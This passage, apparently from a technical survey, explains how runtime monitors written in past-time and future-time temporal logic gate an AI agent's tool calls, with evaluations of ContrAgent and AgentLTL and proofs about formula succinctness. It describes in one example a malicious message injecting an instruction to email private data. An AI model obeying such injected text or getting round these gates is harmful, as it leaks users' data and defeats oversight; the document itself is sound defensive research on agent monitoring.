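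Refusing a call cannot break a precondition rule, because the rule is true at every event where the restricted action doesn't occur. The gate refuses a call only when allowing it would break a rule. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls this transparent enforcement and gives the example of blocking the use of personal data only when no consent has come before it. The method works only for events that the gate can prevent. The gate can block a payment, but if a manager withdraws an approval by telephone, it can only update its bits to record the withdrawal.

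The temporary copy matters most when there are several rules. Suppose payments need both a verified customer and an unused approval, and the agent proposes approve, pay, verify, pay. The gate keeps a pair of bits, the first for "once verify" and the second for the unused approval. The table compares a gate that discards a refused call with one that mistakenly records it as a payment.

| Proposed call | Refused calls discarded | Bits after | Refused calls recorded as payments | Bits after |
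|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | allowed | 0, 1 | allowed | 0, 1 |
| pay | refused | 0, 1 | refused | 0, 0 |
| verify | allowed | 1, 1 | allowed | 1, 0 |
| pay | allowed | 1, 0 | refused | 1, 0 |

Both gates rightly refuse the first payment, but the faulty one also clears the approval bit and therefore refuses the second payment too.

Testing the single-use rule alone would not reveal this mistake, because that rule refuses a payment only when the approval bit is already 0, and recording the attempt leaves the bit at 0. The mistake causes errors when one rule refuses a call that another accepts. A developer who runs a separate monitor for each rule must therefore collect all the verdicts first, then update either every monitor or none.

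A monitor can also keep the attempt in the trace instead of discarding it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses a Reelay monitor to guard the actions of an agent that responds to computer-security incidents, and both attempts and completed actions advance the monitor's logical time. An attempt then has a position in the trace, but it need not make "pay" true. The approval bit stays set after such an attempt because the event is neither a payment nor a revocation. However, a condition such as "yesterday approve" no longer holds at the next event, because the attempt is now the previous event.

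The gate must also finish each decision, including the state update, before it starts the next. If the agent proposes two payments at once and the gate evaluates both before updating, the approval bit is still 1 for each, and both pass. In *Trident* (2026), a security design that uses three language models, a successful payment uses up a single-use permission. A gate that uses up the permission only when the payment succeeds, rather than when it sends the call, must also hold back further payments until the result arrives.

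### Time windows

Havelund and Roşu left real time and data values for later work, but Chomicki had already treated both for databases. In *Real-time integrity constraints* (1992), he proposed past-time operators with clock times for writing database rules and developed ways to check those rules without storing the history.

To check a condition with a time window, the program can store a timestamp instead of a bit. A bit that records only whether a verification has occurred is enough for "once verify", which stays true after the first verification. But "once within 10 minutes verify" becomes false when the latest verification is more than 10 minutes old, even if no new event occurs. The program can therefore store the time of the latest verification and compare it with the time of the proposed call. For "not revoke since within 10 minutes approve", it stores the time of the latest approval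 and erases it when a revocation arrives. Each condition needs only one timestamp, so the memory still doesn't grow with the trace.

When a window has a minimum as well as a maximum age, the program has to keep more than the latest time. Suppose a payment must come between two and ten minutes after a verification, and the agent verifies the customer at 12:00 and again at 12:05. At 12:06 the second verification is too recent, but the first one permits a payment. At 12:12 the first has expired and the second permits a payment, so the program has to keep both times.

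The general solution in Toman's survey chapter *Logical Data Expiration* is to store ages. For a limit of c time units, the program records ages from 0 to c and uses c + 1 for anything older. At each event, it adds the elapsed time to every stored age. A ten-minute limit measured in whole seconds therefore has only 602 possible ages, from 0 to 601, however long the run lasts.

For this bound, Toman requires consecutive events to be at least some fixed time apart. In Toman's example without this requirement, events come closer and closer together, so that all of them fit within one unit of time, and the number of different ages grows with the number of events. Rounding an agent's timestamps to whole seconds restores the bound, although a decision near the limit may then be up to a second off.

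### Rules about particular customers and payments

The bit for "once verify" also doesn't record which customer the agent verified. If the agent handles several customers in one run, verifying one of them would permit payments to all the others. To require that the agent verified the same customer it is paying, the checker must store which customers the agent has verified.

Chomicki's *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (1995) shows how to check rules about how data in a database may change over time, called temporal integrity constraints, without keeping every past state. The method adds auxiliary tables to the current state, one for each temporal subformula. Each table lists the values for which its subformula is true.

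The update rules stay the same, with tables in place of bits. For "once verify this customer", the program adds each newly verified customer to the table. For "not revoke this payee since approve this payee", it deletes any payee whose approval is revoked by the current event, then adds any payee the event approves. When the agent proposes a payment, the program looks up the payee in that table. If a formula mentions no particular customer or payee, its table has no columns and is equivalent to a stored bit.

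According to Toman, the data stored in these tables grows at most in proportion to d^k, where d is the number of different data values that have appeared and k is the number of columns in the widest table. He calls an encoding bounded if its size does not depend on the length of the history, and Chomicki's method meets this definition. If the same 50 customers keep returning, a one-column table never has more than 50 rows. But if a service sees new customers every day, d increases and the tables can keep growing for as long as the service runs. This bound is weaker than the one for rules without data, which need only a fixed number of bits.

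Two equivalent ways of writing a rule can need tables of very different sizes. Suppose a condition requires that the agent has verified customer x and approved payee y, in either order. In the formula "once (once verify x and once approve y)", the outer "once" needs a table of pairs, which has a million rows if there are 1,000 verified customers and 1,000 approved payees. The formula "once verify x and once approve y" is true at exactly the same events but needs only two tables of 1,000 rows each.

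Sankar and colleagues handle a common case by giving their operators scopes. A rule can limit an operator to events that share a person, conversation or resource, so "the previous observation of this order" skips events about other orders. A checker could do this by keeping a separate small set of bits for each order. Kekatos and colleagues used two general tools for rules with data, DejaVu and VeriMon, to cross-check their results on STAC's recorded attacks.

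Some tables would be infinite. "Historically not revoke this payee" is true for every payee whose approval nobody has revoked, including all those not in the log. Here the solution is to store the revoked payees and check that the proposed payee is not among them. Toman's version of the logic excludes formulas that would produce infinite tables. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, by Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, allows unrestricted negation and variables that range over infinitely many values.

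Suppose a payment of x dollars needs an earlier approval with a limit of at least x. If the comparison is inside "once", the table would have to contain every amount up to the highest limit so far. When a payment arrives, however, x is known, and the program can search the old approvals for a high enough limit. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) describes a checker that determines before the run which subformulas can have tables, then searches the stored log for the rest during the run.

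Chowdhury and colleagues used artificial traces to compare this checker with one that only searches the log. This checker was up to 6.5 times as fast on rules from the American medical-privacy law HIPAA and up to 1.5 times as fast on rules from the American financial-privacy law GLBA. It was not always faster, because it sometimes maintained tables that no later event used. For the spending limit, moving the comparison outside "once" removes the need for a search, because the program can then store the limits and compare x with them when the payment arrives.

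Approvals for particular payments also need stored values. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves an email reply, and the approval permits the next email with any content. A malicious message contains an instruction to email private data. If the model follows it before the agent sends the reply, the monitor lets the data out and then refuses the reply, because the injected email used up the approval. If the approval specifies the exact content, the monitor allows the injected email only if it is identical to the approved reply.

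For payments, the single-use rule needs a table with columns for the payee and the amount. An approval adds a row, and a matching payment or revocation deletes it. The table can hold approvals for different payments at the same time, which a single bit could not. But two approvals for the same payee and amount still produce only one row, so they permit only one payment. To permit two, the approvals need different reference numbers, and each payment must include the number of the approval it uses.

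All these savings depend on knowing the rules in advance. The bits and tables keep only what the current rules need, and Toman points out that no data can safely be thrown away if someone may later ask arbitrary questions about the past. Suppose an administrator adds the rule "never pay after closing the case" mid-run. The checker has no bit for closings, and starting the new bit at its usual value would assume that none has occurred, so the checker has to replay the old events to find the right value. A full log is therefore worth keeping for new rules and audits, even if the gate never reads it to check a call.

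## Checking a future-time version of the same rule

Past-time logic suits call-by-call checking for four reasons: a past-time condition depends only on what has already happened, updating it takes little computation, nobody has to build a large automaton beforehand, and the checker refuses the call that breaks the rule. For a simple prerequisite, a future-time version of the same rule mostly has these properties too, so they give little reason to prefer past-time logic in that case.

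### Verdicts on an unfinished run

LTLf defines whether a formula is true on a complete trace, but during a run the checker has only a prefix. Suppose the agent has obtained an approval but has neither verified the customer nor paid. If the run stopped here, the formula "not pay, weak-until verify" would be true. If the run continues, a payment as the next event would make the formula permanently false, while a verification would make it permanently true. By contrast, the past-time condition "once verify" is false at the approval regardless of what happens next.

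The complete past-time rule is "always (pay implies once verify)", and its "always" also looks forward. The next event could be an unverified payment, so this rule is as unsettled on the prefix as the weak-until rule, which holds on exactly the same traces. In the past-time rule, however, the uncertainty comes only from the "always" at the front, and a gate can handle that by refusing any call that would make the rest of the rule false. In the weak-until rule, the whole formula is unsettled, so the checker needs some way to judge unfinished runs.

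De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts, which are standard in runtime monitoring:

- satisfied for now: the prefix satisfies the formula, but some continuation would violate it;
- violated for now: the prefix violates the formula, but some continuation would satisfy it;
- permanently satisfied: the prefix satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation;
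- permanently violated: the prefix violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

Every prefix has exactly one of these verdicts. On the example run (verify, approve, revoke, pay, approve, pay, pay), the prerequisite is permanently satisfied from the first event. The rule that an approval must stand is satisfied for now through position 3 and permanently violated from position 4. "Eventually close" is violated for now at all seven positions.

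LTLf cannot always express these verdicts. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that LTLf cannot, in general, describe the set of prefixes that can still be extended to satisfy a given formula. They therefore use a richer logic that adds regular expressions.

Other authors judge finite traces differently, and the *RuleRunner technical report* (2013) lists four competing semantics. The choice of semantics can determine whether a run passes. Suppose the agent must never make two payments in a row, and the rule is written as "always (pay implies next not pay)". On the run verify, approve, pay, this formula is false in LTLf because "next" requires another event after the payment. Roşu and Havelund, in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, treat the last state as if it repeated forever, so the formula is also false for them because the payment repeats. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025),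 in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, check finished agent runs with a general verification tool and add a final state in which no tool event occurs. The formula is then true because the state after the payment is not another payment.

A weak "next", which is true at the end of a trace, can repair the LTLf version. The past-time condition "not yesterday pay" doesn't need this repair because its value at the payment doesn't depend on later events. Past-time rules do need a convention for the first event, but that event stays the same throughout a run, while the last event changes with every new call.

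### Rewriting the formula after each event

A checker can compute a verdict by rewriting the formula after each event into one that the rest of the run must satisfy. Roşu and Havelund, who also designed the past-time monitors described earlier, developed this method at NASA for future-time rules.

The method relies on splitting each operator into a part about the present event and a part about the next one. "A weak-until B" is true if B is true now, or if A is true now and the run does not break "A weak-until B" from the next event on. For "not pay, weak-until verify", this gives three cases:

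- After a verification, the formula becomes "true".
- After a payment, it becomes "false".
- After any other event, it stays as it is.

The rule for revocable approvals works similarly. It is "ban and renewal", where "ban" stands for "not pay, weak-until approve" and "renewal" stands for "always (revoke implies ban)". An approval turns "ban" into "true", which leaves only "renewal". A revocation brings back "ban and renewal". A payment makes the formula false if "ban" is present and otherwise changes nothing. Until a violation, the formula therefore alternates between "ban and renewal" and "renewal", which correspond to the two values of the bit in the past-time monitor.

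The program must also simplify the formula as it rewrites it. If a revocation arrives while "ban" is already present, rewriting produces "ban and ban and renewal". Unless the program removes the duplicates, the formula grows with each further revocation.

For rules like these, updating a future-time formula by rewriting it also takes only a few steps and doesn't require rereading the trace, so past-time logic has no special advantage there. But Roşu and Havelund show that for some formulas, the rewritten formula can become exponentially larger than the original, however it is simplified. A past-time monitor stores the same number of bits throughout the trace.

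Their paper also describes a method for checking future-time formulas in time proportional to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It computes the value at each event from the value at the next event, so it has to start at the end of the run and work backwards. For a past-time formula, the same calculation works forwards, so it can be done during the run.

### A three-state automaton

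A checker can instead do all the rewriting in advance and store the result as a DFA. The formula "not pay, weak-until verify" can take three forms (itself, "true" and "false"), so its DFA has three states. The run starts in "waiting", the state for the formula itself.

| State | After verify | After pay | After any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | verified | broken | waiting | satisfied for now |
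| verified | verified | verified | verified | permanently satisfied |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | permanently violated |

A run that ends in "waiting" or "verified" keeps the rule, and one that ends in "broken" does not. "Waiting" is only satisfied for now because the run can still move from there to "broken". A run cannot leave the other two states, so their verdicts are permanent. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that marking each state of a single automaton in this way gives the right verdict on every prefix. None of the three states is violated for now, because the rule contains no obligation. The DFA for "eventually close" starts in a state that is violated for now and moves to a permanently satisfied one when the agent closes the case.

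The bit in the past-time monitor for "once verify" is 0 when the DFA is in "waiting" and 1 when it is in "verified". The monitor has no counterpart to "broken" because it reports a violation without storing it.

A DFA this small takes very little computation to build. In the worst case, however, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is the main support for the premise about large automata. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, cite evidence that such growth tends not to occur in practice. They also built automata for mirrored formulas, in which "yesterday" replaces "next" and "since" replaces "until". In theory, the automata for these past-time formulas have a much lower maximum size, but in the tests they were often about as large as the automata for the original formulas, or larger.

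A mirrored formula describes the same traces read backwards, which is usually a different rule, so these tests don't compare two versions of one rule. They suggest that past-time operators alone don't guarantee a small automaton. A past-time monitor avoids listing the states by storing bits, and rewriting avoids it by producing only the formulas that a particular run reaches.

### Which call the checker refuses

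Suppose the agent proposes approve, pay, verify, pay. The table shows how the DFA and the past-time monitor handle these calls, first as monitors that only report violations and then as gates that refuse calls that violate the rule.

| Call | DFA state after, reporting only | Past-time monitor, reporting only | Either one as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | waiting | no payment to check | allowed |
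| pay | broken | violation | refused |
| verify | broken | no payment to check | allowed |
| pay | broken | keeps the rule | allowed |

The two make the same decisions when used as gates. When the DFA gate refuses a payment, it discards the payment and goes back to "waiting", so the verification can still move it to "verified". It never stores the state "broken", so it needs only one bit to record which of the other two states it is in.

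When the two monitors are used for reporting, the DFA for the whole rule stays in "broken" after the first violation and gives no information about later payments. The past-time monitor checks each payment separately, which is useful when auditing finished runs. Under the rule that each approval covers one payment, the example run has violations at positions 4 and 7. The past-time monitor reports both, but the DFA is already in "broken" from position 4, so it can't show the second.

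Rewriting can also report a violation too late. Roşu and Havelund give an example of a formula that requires A to be both true and false two events from now. No run can satisfy it, but the rewriting program finds the contradiction only when those events arrive. To find it at once, the program would have to test after every event whether any continuation could still satisfy the formula, which Roşu and Havelund describe as very computationally demanding. A complete DFA has no such delay. Rewriting also has no delay for the prerequisite and approval rules above, because the formula becomes false at the forbidden payment.

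Refusing the offending call also assumes that only one call is to blame. A DFA that combines all the rules can refuse an earlier call that would make a later required action impossible. Separate precondition rules don't check for this.

### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a system that checks future-time rules while an agent runs. Each rule is a contract with two parts, both written in LTLf. The assumption describes what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid authorization data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorized limit. Because the two parts are separate, a report can show whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

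In theory, each of a contract's two parts has its own DFA. In practice, ContrAgent rewrites both formulas after each event instead of building the full DFAs, and the paper acknowledges that this can delay violation reports. By default, ContrAgent blocks any proposed call that would permanently violate either part, removes it from the monitored trace and tells the model why, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund. At the end of a session, it reminds the agent of any obligations that are still open and counts those that stay open as failures.

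One of the sample rules states a prerequisite for refunds in the weak-until form. Another rule is meant to require a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. Its formula, "(not send until confirm) or always not send", has the same form as the refund rule and doesn't mention the reading, so a confirmation given before the reading would satisfy it. The intended rule is "always (read implies (not send, weak-until confirm))". The past-time version, "always (send implies not (not confirm since read))", is about as long, and its double negation arguably makes it harder to read.

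The main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and was given 40 tasks per domain.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
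| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the procedures were only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because the checker only stops wrong calls and the model still has to find the right ones.

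On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. To test whether misread events explained the misses, Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential proposition, which raised the share caught by 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the contracts did not cover the remaining cases. Rewriting the same contracts in past-time logic would not cover them either.

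On a laptop, the median time to check a proposed call was 0.097 milliseconds on SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, and 0.592 milliseconds on recorded runs from τ²-bench, with 43 contracts. 99% of the τ²-bench checks took no more than 1.38 milliseconds. These times include evaluating the propositions. A single model call usually takes far longer, so a past-time monitor could hardly save noticeable time on rules of this kind.

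### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) takes a simpler approach to the same task. Before each tool call, the system adds the proposed call to the prefix and re-evaluates the rules on the whole prefix. The rules can refer to particular values, so a rule can require the agent to eventually write back every file it has read. The system enforces a rule during the run only if some prefix could violate it permanently, and it checks pure obligations at the end.

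AgentLTL's basic proposition "Before(verify, pay)" shows why an ordinary truth value is not enough on a prefix. It is true if the first verification precedes the first payment, and false if either is missing. It is therefore false after a lone verification, which is harmless, and after a lone payment, which no later event can repair. A gate that blocked every call with a "false" result would block the verification too, so AgentLTL blocks a call only when the violation is definite. The past-time rule "pay implies once verify" is true after a lone verification and false after a lone payment, so a gate can use its value directly.

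Evaluating the whole prefix again also takes more work as the run gets longer. If each check reads the prefix once, a run of n calls requires n(n + 1)/2 event reads. For 50 calls that is 1,275 reads, compared with 50 for a monitor that updates its state. Even 1,275 reads are little work for a computer, and the correct solutions in AgentLTL's benchmark have at most 50 calls. The paper doesn't report the time per call.

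The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists. It uses artificial arithmetic tools so that a program can generate the correct sequence of calls. Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the system blocked nothing. In "block-and-warn", it refused a violating call with a warning but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied.

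Block-and-warn raised the average compliance of five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 0.596 to 0.867, and Gemma-4-31B reached the highest score, up from 0.789 to 0.961. Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.874 to 0.829, and Qwen3.5-397B from 0.909 to 0.896. Soft-block lowered the scores of three models, since a run that ends early cannot complete its remaining steps. In the baseline, every model did worst on rules about the overall order of calls.

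Better compliance did not reliably produce better answers. Under block-and-warn, average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but only because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B made large gains. The other five models became less accurate, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell from 94% to 71%. These losses stem from how models respond to blocked calls, so a past-time gate that refused the same calls with the same warnings should also cause them.

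### What remains of the past-time advantage

Neither the ContrAgent nor the AgentLTL evaluation compares its checker with a past-time monitor. For a prerequisite such as "verify before paying", the comparison would show little difference, because past-time and future-time checkers block the same calls with negligible overhead.

A past-time rule is still more direct, because the gate evaluates the same condition that the author wrote. A developer who wants to know why the gate refused a payment can look up which part of the condition was false. The past-time monitor's memory is also fixed in advance, which matters for larger formulas because a rewritten formula or a DFA may grow exponentially or worse.

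The past-time gate also needs no separate treatment of unfinished runs, as long as every rule is a precondition. If the policy adds a rule that the agent must close each case, the checker has to distinguish a duty that is still open from one the agent has failed to meet, whether the other rules are written in past-time or future-time logic.

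## Equal power, different length: past-time and future-time formulas compared

The prerequisite, the revocable approval and the ban on payments after closing each have a past-time and a future-time version that hold on the same traces. A general theorem guarantees such a counterpart for every formula, but it puts no useful limit on the counterpart's length. Some properties have a short formula in one logic and only enormous ones in the other, and which logic has the shorter formula depends on the property.

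To compare the succinctness of two logics, researchers take a family of properties, one for each number n, and measure how fast the shortest formula in each logic grows with n. One logic can be exponentially more succinct than another if its formulas grow in proportion to n, while every formula for the same properties in the other logic is at least 2^(cn) long, for some fixed c above zero.

### What both logics can express

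Laroussinie and colleagues credit the equal-power theorem to Kamp (1968) and to Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi (1980). For every LTL formula with past operators, some formula with only future operators has the same truth value at the first event of every trace. The two formulas may have different truth values at later events, as the two versions of the prerequisite can.

Gabbay also gave a method for finding the future-only formula, and *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (2026) applies it in two steps. It first rewrites the original formula as a combination of pure-past and pure-future parts that is true at exactly the same events. It then evaluates the pure-past parts at the first event, where "yesterday A" becomes "false" and "A since B" becomes "B".

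Laroussinie and colleagues give a small example of two equivalent formulas, "eventually (b and historically (a or b))" and "a until b". If the first formula is true, b holds at some event. At every event before the earliest such event, "a or b" is true and b is false, so a is true, as "a until b" requires. The second formula immediately implies the first.

Software can build automata from formulas with both past and future operators without first removing the past ones. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell, 2026) gives direct translations for such formulas.

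On finite traces, pure-past LTL and LTLf also define the same properties. According to Aminof and colleagues, these are the properties that first-order logic can define over finite traces. Star-free regular expressions, which may use "not" but lack the star for "any number of repetitions", can describe the same properties.

Every safety property that LTL can define on infinite sequences has a formula of the form "always P", where P is pure-past. This result supports the precondition form. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, credit it to Chang, Manna and Pnueli, who built on work by Zuck. A prefix is good if at least one continuation satisfies the property. A sequence satisfies a safety property exactly when all its prefixes are good, so P only has to describe the good prefixes, and "always" applies P to each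 prefix.

If every event is a call to one of five tools, "always P" is the same as five precondition rules: "always (pay implies P)", "always (close implies P)" and so on. An author who writes only precondition rules can therefore still express every safety rule that LTL can.

### A property outside both

Suppose a shop wants a manager to review every second payment. The rule needs the condition "the number of payments so far is even", and neither logic can express it.

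The update rules for past operators are enough to prove this. Take a run in which every event is a payment. On this run, the truth value of any pure-past formula stops changing at some point:

- A proposition has the same value at every event.
- If A and B have stopped changing, so have "not A" and "A and B".
- "Yesterday A" stops changing one event after A does.
- For "A since B", wait until A and B have both stopped changing. If B is true, "A since B" is true from then on. If both are false, it is false from then on. If only A is true, "A since B" keeps its previous value at every further event.

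"Once" and "historically" can be defined with "since" and "not", so they need no separate treatment. In a run where every event is a payment, the truth value of any pure-past formula eventually stops changing, but the truth value of "the number of payments so far is even" changes at every event. No pure-past formula can therefore express it, and by the equal-power theorem, no LTLf formula can either.

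A programmer could track this condition with a single bit that flips at each payment. The temporal operators can set, clear or keep a bit, or copy a value from the previous event, but they cannot flip a stored bit. They can express fixed limits. For example, a cap of two payments is "always (pay implies not yesterday once (pay and yesterday once pay))".

Dax, Klaedtke and Lange give an example with the same difficulty in *On Regular Temporal Logics with Past*. Several processes take turns, and a process may send data only if the number of switches since the last restart leaves a certain remainder when divided by N. They extend the logic with regular expressions that can look backward, and their formula for this rule grows only in proportion to N.

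### Why past operators can save so much length

The standard proof that past operators can shorten a formula exponentially uses propositions p0 to pn and the property that every event that agrees with the first event on p1 to pn also agrees with it on p0.

For n = 2, suppose a run consists only of payments. Let p1 mean that the payment goes to a foreign account, p2 that it is in dollars, and p0 that the agent deducted tax. If a payment has the same account type and currency as the first one, the property requires the agent to treat both the same way for tax.

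| Position | Foreign account (p1) | In dollars (p2) | Taxed (p0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |

This run has the property because only the payment at position 3 has the same account type and currency as the first, and the agent taxed both payments.

To write the property with past operators, let "first" stand for "not yesterday true", which is true only at the first event. From any event, "once (first and p1)" then gives the value that p1 had at the first event. The formula for n = 2 is:

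always (((p1 iff once (first and p1)) and (p2 iff once (first and p2))) implies (p0 iff once (first and p0)))

Each further proposition adds one comparison, so the length grows in proportion to n.

Without past operators, the formula can no longer look up the first event's values from a later event. An author can instead write one clause for each combination of p1 and p2. The clause for payments in dollars to foreign accounts is:

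(p1 and p2) implies (always ((p1 and p2) implies p0) or always ((p1 and p2) implies not p0))

If the first payment has this combination, the clause requires every payment with the combination to have the same tax treatment as the first. Each of the other three combinations needs a similar clause. Each further proposition doubles the number of clauses, so n = 10 requires 1,024.

A long future-time translation of a past-time formula doesn't rule out a short one, but Laroussinie and colleagues proved in 2002 that some formulas have no short translation. *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* (Markey, 2003) covers the same gap in length. The argument is based on the number of states that an automaton needs.

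**Step 1 is to strengthen the property.** Suppose F is a future-only formula for the property. F depends only on the current event and later ones, so "always F" applies the property at every event as if that event were the first. "Always F" therefore means that any two events that agree on p1 to pn also agree on p0. The run in the table breaks this stronger property because the agent taxed the payment at position 4 but not the one at position 2.

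The second step is to count the states. For n = 2 there are four combinations of p1 and p2. A tax policy determines for each combination whether the agent deducts tax, so there are 2^4 = 16 policies. For each policy, repeating a sequence of four payments that goes through all the combinations forever gives an infinite sequence with the stronger property, so an automaton for the property must accept it.

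Suppose the automaton can be in the same state after the first four payments under two different policies. Then it would also accept a sequence that begins with four payments under one policy and continues forever under the other. Acceptance depends only on which states the automaton visits infinitely often, so the different beginning doesn't matter. But the two policies disagree about some combination, so the mixed sequence breaks the property. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each policy, which makes at least 16 states. In general it needs at least 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

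Step 3 converts the bound on automaton size into a bound on formula length. An LTL formula of length m has an equivalent nondeterministic automaton with at most 2^(cm) states, for some constant c. Here 2^(cm) must be at least 2^(2^n), so m must be at least 2^n/c. "Always F" is one symbol longer than F, so the length of F is also exponential in n.

The argument does not apply to the formula with past operators, because "once (first and p1)" still refers to the actual first event when "always" stands in front. The stronger property, about any two events, has no short formula even with past operators. It can be expressed by putting "always now" in front of the short past-time formula, where "now" is an operator that cuts off everything before the current event. Laroussinie and colleagues therefore conclude that "now" can make formulas exponentially shorter still.

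Laroussinie and colleagues show that the future-only formula must have exponentially many different parts, so naming the repeated ones would not keep it short. Checking a system model against the shorter past-time formulas is also no harder, at least in theory. Markey notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete with or without past operators, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Adding "now" makes it EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially.

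### On finite traces, either logic can be shorter

The proof above concerns infinite sequences, but an agent's run is finite. Artale and colleagues compared pure-past LTL with LTLf on finite traces and found that each can express some properties with exponentially shorter formulas than the other.

They use a slightly simpler property: some later event agrees with the first event on all of p0 to pn. A short pure-past formula, judged at the last event, is:

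once (not first and (p0 iff once (first and p0)) and ... and (pn iff once (first and pn)))

(The published formula has nothing that plays the part of "not first". It therefore also accepts any trace whose first event makes all the propositions false. The correction adds only a few symbols.)

To show that every LTLf formula for this property is long, let G be any such formula. "Eventually G" means that two events agree on all the propositions, so "not eventually G" means that no two events do. For n = 2 there are three propositions and so eight combinations of values. Take a run that goes through any four of these and then through the other four. No combination repeats, so an automaton for "not eventually G" must accept the run.

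There are 70 ways to choose the first four combinations. If the automaton could reach the same state after two different choices, it would also accept one choice followed by the remainder of the other, which always repeats a combination. So it needs at least 70 states for n = 2, and at least 2^(2^n) in general. Every LTLf formula has a nondeterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so G must be exponentially long in n.

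This differs from the published proof in one step. Artale and colleagues claim the doubly exponential bound for "eventually G" itself, and Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*. But a nondeterministic automaton for "eventually G" can guess which event will recur, store that event's combination and wait for a match. Such an automaton needs only 2^(n+1) + 2 states, or ten for n = 2. The bound does hold for the negation of "eventually G", and "not" adds only one symbol to the formula, so their theorem stands.

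The gap in the other direction follows from reading traces backwards. Replacing each past operator with its future counterpart gives a formula of the same length. The new formula has the same value at the first event of a reversed trace as the old formula has at the last event of the original trace.

Reversing the property gives a new one: some earlier event agrees with the last event on all of p0 to pn. If "last" stands for "not next true", a short LTLf formula for it is:

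eventually (not last and (p0 iff eventually (last and p0)) and ... and (pn iff eventually (last and pn)))

If the new property also had a short pure-past formula, replacing the formula's operators would produce a short LTLf formula for the original property, which is impossible. Every pure-past formula for the new property is therefore exponentially long.

Counting the bits a past-time monitor stores gives the same result without any reversal. For n = 2, the monitor must determine at each event whether that event's combination has occurred before, so it must record which of the eight combinations have occurred. There are 2^8 = 256 possible sets, and any two of them require different answers for some next event, so the monitor needs at least eight bits. Each temporal operator provides only one bit, so the formula needs at least eight temporal operators. In general, it needs at least 2^(n+1).

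The two results have the same explanation. A past-time formula can find the first event from anywhere in the trace, because only that event has no predecessor. However, once an operator has moved back to an earlier event, the formula cannot refer to the event it started from. Similarly, an LTLf formula can find the last event from anywhere in the trace, but cannot refer to its starting event once an operator has moved forward.

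### Automaton sizes and translations

In the worst case, the size of the DFA is exponential in the formula's length for a pure-past formula and doubly exponential for an LTLf formula. The usual construction first turns the LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can already be exponentially large. Each state of the DFA then represents a set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in, and the number of such sets can be exponential in that automaton's number of states.

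The doubly exponential size is sometimes unavoidable, as it is for the property that the last event repeats an earlier one. The LTLf formula for this property grows in proportion to n, but the DFA must distinguish every set of combinations that may have occurred, which is 256 sets for n = 2 and 65,536 for n = 3. Rewriting the formula in past-time logic first would not help, because the past-time formula is exponentially long.

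The best translation of full LTLf into pure-past LTL that Artale and colleagues knew of in 2023 builds a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic, and then turns the DFA into a formula by breaking it down into a chain of simpler automata. Each step can cause exponential growth, so the result can be triply exponential in the length of the original formula, while the proved lower bound is only singly exponential.

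*An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) shows how to translate two restricted forms of LTL into past-time formulas. One form allows only the temporal operators "next" and "eventually", the other only "next" and "always", and both apply "not" only to propositions. The past-time formula is at most exponentially long in the length of the original. Some of these formulas have no shorter past-time version, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The researchers built the algorithm into BLACK, a program for reasoning about temporal logic.

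The algorithm first moves each "next" to the front of the formula. For example, a ban on two payments in a row is violated if "eventually (pay and next pay)" is true. The algorithm rewrites "pay and next pay" as "next (yesterday pay and pay)". "Eventually next" means the same as "next eventually", so the full formula becomes "next eventually (yesterday pay and pay)". The "next" at the front is unnecessary because "yesterday pay" is false at the first event. Negating the result gives the precondition rule "always (pay implies not yesterday pay)".

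The exponential growth comes from splitting the formula into separate cases. Artale and colleagues give the example "eventually ((p1 implies eventually q1) and (p2 implies eventually q2))". Each implication can be true in two ways, so the algorithm produces four cases, and n implications would produce 2^n cases.

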